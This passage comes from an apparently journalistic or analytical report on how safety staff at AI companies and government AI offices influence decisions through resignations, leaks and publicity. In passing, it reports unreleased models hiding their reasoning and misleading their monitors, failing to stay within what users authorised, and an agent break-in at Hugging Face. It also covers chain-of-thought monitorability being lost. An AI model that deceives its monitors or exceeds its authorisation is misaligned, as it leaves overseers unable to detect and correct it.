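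The two employees who backed him did work on safety. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only methods that could "nudge" models towards better behaviour.

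Their support was strong evidence that informed people inside Anthropic shared Coxon's fear, but weaker evidence for his charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he also believed the company was trying its best. A reader who saw only the words "Jacob is correct here" could easily have missed this qualification.

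Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) suggests that earlier departures attracted less attention because there was hardly any organised public opposition to data centres when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, or when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later. In February and March 2026, polls began to show that most people opposed data centres. The explanation is plausible, but people can object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without worrying about extinction. AI was also already in the news because OpenAI announced a major mathematical proof by an unreleased model on the day Coxon resigned.

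### How a public statement helped staff organise

One of Coxon's colleagues remarked in the Anthropic group chat that many of them already knew the warning. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and added that this was a good thing. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that the *New York Times* saw the chat.

The posts could still change how staff behaved, because people who share a worry may not know how many others share it or would admit to it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told the newspaper that people had kept quiet for fear of looking too alarmist or extreme. Schulman had made a related point about the July letter, which he thought would help create common knowledge. Common knowledge of a problem within a company means that employees know about it and know that their colleagues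 do too. Raising it with an executive then feels less risky, because the employee can expect support and the executive cannot easily dismiss the complaint as one person's eccentricity.

According to The Irish Times, employees across the companies talked in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners after the resignation. Six people said that AI workers had urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. The reporters saw the chat messages, but they relied on those six people for the conversations with executives. If their account is right, a statement made outside one company helped workers inside several make a stronger demand than the July signatories, who had asked for the means to slow down later.

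Coxon did not start this organising. The Irish Times reports that staff had been meeting since July, and that by September there were so many petitions and private safety chats that some workers joked about losing track. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff had also begun as an informal side project before Mishkin announced it on 10 September. She said many people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The early reports described the coalition's hopes, and cannot show whether it has changed any company's decision.

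Altman addressed his employees that week. Two people who attended the meeting said he was willing to slow down if rival laboratories did too, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed. The *New York Times* did not give the day of the meeting, so it is unclear whether he was responding to the uproar over Coxon.

### The September promises

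Coxon's resignation could have affected Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which appeared four days later. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months.

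He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He made clear that pacing did not mean halting training, so the workers who had spent the week asking for a pause did not get one.

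Altman quickly agreed and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. He added that the company had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei.

#### Whether executives already agreed

Altman's remark is convenient for him, but evidence from before the resignation supports it. Two days before Coxon's posts, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Nolan reports that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules for every company. Amodei had signed the July letter, and his company had made its own case in June. Neither Pachocki nor Amodei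 needed Coxon to persuade him that the industry might have to slow down.

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it explained why it would not slow down alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company said the risk depended on what all the leading developers did. This made slowing down a collective action problem, because everyone might be safer if all the developers slowed down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Amodei's September plan fits that reasoning, since most of the slowing would happen only if rivals and governments agreed.

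Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the timing of the essay "impeccable" because Coxon had made safety a mainstream concern, the summer's hacks had made that concern look reasonable, and Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead of their competitors to be somewhat cautious. On this reading, the resignation gave Amodei a more receptive audience for something he already wanted to say. That would fit Martin Linsky's finding that press attention in Washington tended to affect the speed of decisions more than their substance.

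The evaluator pledge is the best candidate for a substantive change, because Anthropic could carry it out alone. However, the July signatories had not asked for it, and Coxon had urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" without specifying evaluators. If the pledge was a concession to staff, it was a smaller one than the pause they wanted. Anthropic may equally have been preparing the pledge for weeks.

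OpenAI's pledge probably had a more immediate cause. Altman made his promise soon after Amodei did, which suggests that he did not want Anthropic to be the only company offering it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes how Amodei encourages this kind of imitation. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them.

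In this account, employees have real influence, but they exert it by choosing where to work rather than through the press. The account also comes from Amodei, who is describing his own company's good effect on others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspected that some candidates mention a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance.

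Influence also ran from the top down. Hubinger quoted Amodei's essay when he wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for researchers to keep safe. A safety researcher who can cite the chief executive has something like the "hunting licence" that Morton Halperin described in government. Managers find it harder to call a concern alarmist when the head of the company has published it.

#### Money, competition law and politics

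Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was hoping for a valuation close to $2 trillion. Cynics read the essay as marketing, on the theory that a product dangerous enough to need slowing down must be very powerful. Companies going public also have to tell investors about serious risks, and Nolan thought these might include existential ones. Executives who expected to disclose such risks in a prospectus had less reason to deny them in September.

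The share sale can explain why Amodei wanted to look responsible, but it explains less well why Anthropic announced a delay to its next model after it had sold the shares. If the company had made its promise only to attract buyers, it would not have needed to do this, although it still had a reputation and a share price to protect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and doubted that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that binds every company can help the leading one keep its lead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* had made a similar point in June. The argument applies less well to Altman, whose company Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic.

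The companies' fear of antitrust law helps explain why their promises relied on the government to arrange a slowdown. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Asking the government to arrange the slowdown avoided that problem and let each company keep working until the government acted.

Lawmakers also put pressure on the companies, partly because of the publicity. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with him and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company worried about such a bill would see voluntary evaluators as a modest step. The Trump administration wanted development to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the resignation that the country could not pause because China would not, and President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal,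 so the executives were not simply trying to please the White House.

### Which promises led to action

| What the companies promised | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| To give outside evaluators employee-like access | Evaluators had started work, with less access than the promise implied |
| To agree on standards and limits with other companies in democracies | Companies had a voluntary accord with the White House; Amodei was still asking for a law |
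| To support agreements with authoritarian governments | The United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |

The companies made the most progress on the evaluator promise. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. thezvi called the original commitment excellent but said it had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies were also protecting their intellectual property.

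Progress on the other two depended on governments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommended outside checks but was not legally binding. By the end of November Amodei was proposing a law with independent audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

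Critics had reason to examine the companies' lobbying as closely as their essays. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. A few days later Altman welcomed outside evaluators, but OpenAI could choose them itself. In October, Anthropic's leaked draft bill raised a similar doubt because it would have made it hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

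### The shelved model and the November warnings

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised it to do. This looks like the outcome the invented tester wanted, with a company holding back a product because of a safety finding.

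It is unclear whether publicity influenced OpenAI's decision to wait. The decision came after the letter, the resignation and Altman's promise, but staff had made no known public demand about this model. The test results were reason enough to wait, and after the summer OpenAI had good cause to fear another escape. In April 2025 the company had overruled its testers' vague doubts about GPT-4o. By September 2026 it had a more definite finding, had been through a serious incident and faced far more public scrutiny. Any of these could explain why it waited this time. If publicity helped, it probably did so by making the test results riskier to ignore.

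Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that, by their account, unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Researchers had seen the most advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer thought these models could be sold safely.

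The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility began in training. An executive could not have satisfied all of these critics.

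The article is unlikely to have caused either change that the companies mentioned in reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had already adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to a delay in starting to train a recent model, probably the one that Amodei announced six days later. A reporter's questions can prompt a company to act before publication, as they did when Meta deleted a few paragraphs from its chatbot rules. But postponing a major training run takes more planning, and this run had originally been due to start that month.

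The article had a quicker effect in Washington, where Senator Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. In early trading that morning, Anthropic's shares also fell below their original sale price for the first time, according to International Business Times UK, but nothing established that the warnings caused the fall.

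## Safety staff in government AI offices

If a tester at a government AI office finds that an unreleased model will help a user attack a power grid, an agency head or minister decides whether to publish the result, warn the developer privately or pass the matter to security officials. In the US government, most of these decision-makers are political appointees, who can lose their posts if they displease the White House.

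Civil-service rules make permanent officials hard to dismiss, although recent recruits on probation have much weaker protection. But officials have more secrets to keep than company researchers do. Federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and some test results are classified. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A company researcher who leaks usually risks her job and perhaps a lawsuit, while an official who describes a classified result to a reporter also risks prison, though such prosecutions have been rare.

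The American office's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer that reads about its unreleased model in a newspaper may stop sharing models early. A leak meant to put pressure on political leaders can therefore make it harder for the office to find later dangers. The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

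### Which kinds of pressure work on a government

Staff can't frighten a minister by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees frightened its board in 2023. A government office may have only a few dozen testers, and a minister who already wants it to be smaller might be glad to see them go. The office also has no paying customers to lose. The closest equivalent is the developers who value its tests, and they sometimes defend it. OpenAI publicly called for the American centre to have more resources and responsibilities, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the *Hindustan Times*. But an office that relies on developers for political support may find it awkward to publish bad news about them.

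Legislatures have more power over a government office than over a company, because they set the office's budget and can summon its leaders. After the Trump administration proposed cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, Congress increased its funding. House members sought money for NIST and the centre again in April 2026, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre permanent, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Such a law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish the centre.

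Audit bodies can also investigate matters a minister would prefer to leave alone. They include inspectors general in American agencies, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office. These bodies can obtain internal documents and question officials, but they often report long after the decision.

Governments also have duties to publish that companies mostly lack. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the centre to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda. Anyone can point to that instruction if the evaluations stop appearing. Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request records without a leaker, but officials can resist. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office withheld key documents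 about its voluntary testing scheme after reaching an agreement in September 2026 with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

### Disputes at the American centre

Nearly all the known disputes come from the American centre, and none of them shows safety staff winning a decision through the press.

#### The objections to Paul Christiano

The earliest case is unusual because staff reportedly objected to the appointment of a prominent safety researcher. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the research group from which METR grew. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST scientists and other staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement partly concerned with human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also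 alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process.

VentureBeat relied on at least two unnamed sources with direct knowledge. It did not say whether these sources worked at NIST, or how many employees had made the threat. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was extremely qualified for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also said he hoped Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would consider what she might lose if NIST's best scientists left.

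Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety anyway, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dated 16 April 2024. Ars Technica then looked for NIST employees who had publicly said they might leave and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so some may have left quietly. If the sources hoped to stop the appointment, they failed, and they may have weakened any later threat to resign.

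#### The planned cuts of February 2025

The next episode looks more like a success. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of job losses at up to about 500. Outside groups protested at once, and Fortune (2025) quoted one advocate who accused the government of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe."

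In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices handling computer chip subsidies and that none were technical staff. The institute's model testers therefore seem to have kept their jobs in that round.

The public outcry may have helped reduce the number of dismissals, but nobody has shown that it did, and NIST did not explain the smaller number. Bloomberg's sources had said that the final number was still undecided, so 500 may have been an upper limit that officials never meant to reach. On 27 February a federal judge in California had also cast doubt on the legality of mass dismissals of probationary staff. The sources may have been employees who spoke to Bloomberg because they were worried about their own jobs, rather than because they wanted to publicise a danger.

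#### A new name and purpose

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

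Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when ministers renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. No staff revolt over either change became well known, nor has any public dispute between staff and leaders at the EU's AI Office. Employees may still have disagreed with their leaders, but without a prominent public dispute there is little to study.

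#### The reports that stopped in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, headed the American centre for only days in April 2026, though accounts differ on whether he had fully started. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had changed its mind about the appointment. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, says the White House, which was feuding with Anthropic, removed Burns after realising he had worked there. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

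Between the two departures, officials restricted what the centre could tell the public. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let the centre test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out Trump's executive order.

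The newspaper's sources were "people familiar with the matter", and nothing identifies them as the centre's staff. Some may have been Cairncross's rivals. The newspaper reported that several administration officials resented his growing influence and thought the order had given the centre's existing work to a new group. In Graham Allison's terms, this was a contest over the action channel, the established route by which a government acts on an issue. A leak about a safety office can come from someone who only wants a different official to control it.

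Three weeks later, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the centre publish its research where possible, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the centre's reports on security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model (NIST, 2026). That month it also worked with the British institute on a preliminary test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. So the halt was either incomplete or temporary, but nothing connects the July reports to the leak or the letter. The reports also suited the administration, which wanted to expose weaknesses in Chinese models, so they don't show that the centre could publish unwelcome findings about American ones.

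Lawmakers remained dissatisfied. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked reports and removed the centre's directors. He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics feared political interference, while others thought being closer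 to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Cairncross lost his job that month. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that a person familiar with the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* he lacked the credentials to do the job well. The government was then facing criticism over cyberattacks and system failures, which explain his removal better than a five-month-old story about unpublished test reports.

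### James Hansen and NASA

Older safety disputes in government are better documented. James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and had been warning Congress about climate change since the 1980s. In December 2005, he told a scientific conference in San Francisco that the United States needed to start cutting greenhouse gas emissions promptly. Later that month, his institute released data indicating that 2005 was probably the warmest year in at least a century.

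According to Hansen, officials at NASA headquarters then ordered its press staff to review his lectures, papers, web postings and interview requests. He said they also warned of "dire consequences" if he kept making such statements. He told his story to Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times*, which published it on 29 January 2006. Leslie McCarthy, a press officer at his institute, supported him and said that George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee at headquarters, had refused to let National Public Radio interview Hansen. NASA denied trying to silence him and said the rules applied to everyone who might seem to speak for the agency.

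Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, demanded an explanation. Within a week, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told employees that press officers should not alter scientists' technical work. Deutsch resigned a few days later, after a blogger discovered that he had not earned the degree he claimed. At the end of March, NASA issued a new media policy that let scientists discuss their work with reporters and offer personal opinions if they labelled them as such.

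In 2008 NASA's inspector general largely confirmed the complaint, finding that from late 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had reduced, marginalised or mischaracterised the climate science that reached the public. The inspector general blamed political appointees in that office but did not establish that officials outside NASA had edited particular press releases.

As at Google DeepMind, publicity led to more freedom to speak but did not change the larger policy. Hansen kept his post until he retired in 2013, and NASA kept a written policy on scientific openness. But President George W. Bush did not adopt the emissions policy Hansen wanted. In February 2006, the same month that Griffin promised openness, NASA removed a phrase about protecting "our home planet" from its mission statement.

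An AI tester would struggle to do what Hansen did. He was already one of the world's best-known climate scientists when he complained about a restriction on his speech. He could describe the restriction without revealing a secret, and a colleague had witnessed part of it. Scientists elsewhere could also check his temperature data against their own, whereas a tester's evidence about an unreleased model may belong to the model's developer.

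### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham worked in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) office that monitored medicines already on sale. In 2004 he and colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. They estimated that people taking high doses of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, had more than three times the usual risk of a serious heart problem. Few patients took them, so the estimate was imprecise.

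Graham wanted to recommend against high doses at a conference in France that August. Emails that later became public show his superiors pressing him to soften his conclusions. One argued that the FDA was not considering a warning against high doses, so Graham should not imply that one was needed. He eventually presented the study with gentler wording.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September. Its own trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the colon had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among long-term users as among people taking a placebo. Vioxx was already off the market when Graham became famous, and Merck's trial is a better explanation for the withdrawal than his study.

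Senator Charles Grassley's Finance Committee investigated and called Graham to testify on 18 November. In a hearing that made national news, he told the senators that the FDA, as then organised, could not protect the country from another Vioxx. He estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and he named five other medicines whose safety needed urgent attention.

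The FDA disputed both Graham's evidence and his conduct. Steven Galson, who was running its drug centre, called Graham's Vioxx estimates "junk science". Graham's lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, a group that defends whistleblowers, said that anonymous callers had posed as whistleblowers and accused him of bullying his staff. The lawyers said they had traced the callers to FDA management. *The Lancet* published the Kaiser study in January 2005, which let outside scientists judge it for themselves.

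After Graham's warnings, the FDA announced a new drug safety board in February 2005, and in April it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, one of the five medicines he had named. Meridia, another of the five, left the American market in 2010, but doctors still prescribe a third, Crestor, so his warnings did not all prove equally urgent. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office criticised the FDA for having no clear process for decisions about drugs already on sale. A 2007 law let the FDA require new safety studies and label changes after approving a drug.

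Graham also wanted an independent safety office, because he believed officials who had approved a drug would resist admitting it was dangerous, but Congress did not create one. He kept his job, and the FDA gained more legal power, but the officials who approved drugs kept much of their authority over later safety decisions. Congress would probably have investigated without him, because millions of people had taken Vioxx, but the inquiry might have concentrated on Merck if he had not brought it internal emails and an expert's account.

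### Reputation as protection

Their agencies' scientific reputations gave Hansen and Graham credibility, even as they criticised those agencies. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied how such reputations affect an agency's power.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter asked why some American agencies between 1862 and 1928 could pursue policies that elected politicians had not wanted at first. The Post Office and parts of the Department of Agriculture gained this freedom, but the Interior Department mostly did not. Carpenter uses "autonomy" to mean that an agency can act on its own views for a sustained period and politicians let it, even though they would have preferred something else.

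He argued that an agency needs three things to achieve this: officials with aims of their own, the competence to carry them out, and support from many groups that don't usually work together. The Agriculture Department's campaign for pure food, for example, had the backing of women's clubs, doctors, journalists and some manufacturers. A congressman could ignore one of those groups, but if he attacked an agency they all trusted, he would have trouble with several kinds of voter at once.

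Carpenter extended the argument to the FDA in *Reputation and Power* (2010). An agency can have a reputation for getting results, protecting people, having technical skill or following fair procedures, and different audiences care about different ones. The FDA's standing grew after 1962, when the public learned that its reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. Drug companies then had to treat the agency's doubts as a serious obstacle. But a valued reputation can make an agency defensive. Graham was telling the FDA that it had failed at the job people admired it for, and some of his superiors responded by attacking his work.

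A government AI office can build standing by publishing test results that developers and independent researchers can check. If the reports repeatedly identify real faults, lawmakers start to cite them, companies take the office's private warnings more seriously, and a minister who suppresses the next report has to explain why. Budd's letter is a small example of this, because he used the centre's earlier work on DeepSeek to argue that the centre should be allowed to publish more.

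It did not give the centre much autonomy. The White House removed Burns and stopped the reports within a few months of each other, and officials left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new federal programme for handling software flaws. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the administration could sideline the centre, and contrasts it with the British institute, the British government's main office for this work. The American centre was less than three years old and had supporters among AI companies, researchers and a few lawmakers. The successful agencies Carpenter describes usually took much longer to build broader alliances.

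Readers are more likely to believe a leak from a government office if its earlier reports were reliable. Suppose an office has published 20 sound reports, a minister blocks the next one, and a tester gives it to a newspaper. If the finding proves right, the office may gain public support. If the result was preliminary and proves wrong, people may also doubt the office's next official report, including work by colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak.

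Even an accurate leak can damage the office's reputation for following fair procedures. Developers may conclude that it cannot keep their secrets, and a minister can present the staff as partisans. A tester considering a leak has to weigh that damage against the harm to the office from staying silent. An office that publishes regularly has a stronger reputation to damage, and can often make its case in the next report instead. If its superiors have stopped it from publishing altogether, a leak does less damage, because its reputation will fade anyway as newer models replace the ones it tested.

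## How employers respond to leaks and public criticism

An employer that faces a leak or a public complaint may limit what its own staff can learn. In rough order of severity, it can reply in public, let fewer people take part in decisions, restrict access to documents, search for the source, or dismiss someone. Employers don't always follow this order, and some take several of these steps at once.

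### From a public reply to a search for the source

A public reply is the easiest response for an employer and takes nothing directly from its staff. A tester keeps her access and can go on arguing. But the reply becomes the official version of events, and employees who know it is incomplete can correct it only by speaking out again. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about two OpenAI employees who had reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this from the *New York Times*, along with the executives' answer that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI had replied on 31 August to an earlier letter from Casar,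 and the lawmakers complained that that reply had not mentioned the warnings.

An employer can also make decisions in smaller meetings. President Johnson settled much of his Vietnam policy at Tuesday lunches with a handful of advisers, partly because he feared that larger meetings would leak. Officials one level down complained that nobody told them clearly what he had decided. Smaller meetings make leaks less likely and easier to trace, but a safety tester who isn't invited may finish her report after executives have already chosen the release date. Those who are invited are also likely to be people the chief executive already trusts, and they may have less reason to object.

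Restricting documents affects the quality of safety work as well as its influence. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only employees admitted to a project could discuss it. The company did this mainly to prevent industrial espionage, not to punish safety leaks, but such barriers restrict safety staff too. A tester who can question a model but cannot see how the company trained it may find a fault without being able to explain it. Executives can more easily overrule a finding that lacks an explanation and a proposed fix.

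Morton Halperin, who wrote about why Washington officials talk to reporters, was himself a suspect in a leak investigation. In May 1969 the *New York Times* revealed that American aircraft were secretly bombing Cambodia. Halperin was working for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, at the time. Kissinger cut back his access to sensitive papers, and Halperin lost much of his ability to influence policy. The FBI tapped his home telephone for 21 months, continuing long after he had left the job, but never established that he was the source.

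Software can now help employers identify leakers. According to AIWI, which relies on what insiders told journalists and lists the case under February 2026, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal emails, documents and Slack messages. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal communications and identify which employees could have seen that information.

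Searching for a leaker by checking who could open every leaked document can produce a convincing list of the wrong people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees and that three news stories each draw on a different document that 200 of them could open. A safety team of 20 that reviews every major launch could open all three as part of its job, so all 20 members would match even if none had ever spoken to a reporter. They would look guilty because, if access were random, each employee would have only a 0.0064 per cent chance of being able to open all three documents, and the company would expect fewer than one match in its whole workforce. If three different people had leaked the documents, perhaps none of the real sources would appear on the list.

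Employees who expect a search for the source of a leak may stop writing things down or move their conversations to private apps. This protects them from being wrongly identified as the source, but it also leaves fewer records for colleagues or for an outside evaluator trying to reconstruct an accident.

### The dispute over readable reasoning

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after the best-documented leak investigation at an AI company. The investigation followed a disagreement over whether people would still be able to read how models reason.

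In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that wrote out its intermediate steps before answering, which made it better at mathematics and programming. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Companies adopted it to improve performance, but safety researchers found they could also read it for signs that a model was planning something it should not do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

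A company could lose the ability to read its models' reasoning by building models that do more of it without putting it into words. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, staff at several AI companies discussed such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

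By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt for another reason, as METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records of the Hugging Face break-in. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. By the end of August, two of the three researchers had work to discuss with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI would soon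 suspect of leaking.

### The article and the investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, more powerful but its thinking less visible. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". Recurrence generally means that a model feeds the results of its internal calculations back into itself, which can replace steps written out as text.

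Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also publicly worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Korbak and the other dismissed researchers later partly supported the concern behind the story. They mentioned in their letter that Korbak had helped find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, but they did not confirm that the technique in the article was responsible.

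Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the same day Washenko (2026) covered them in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*.

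The researchers have described what OpenAI told each of them:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels, and the way he communicated with METR was at fault | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
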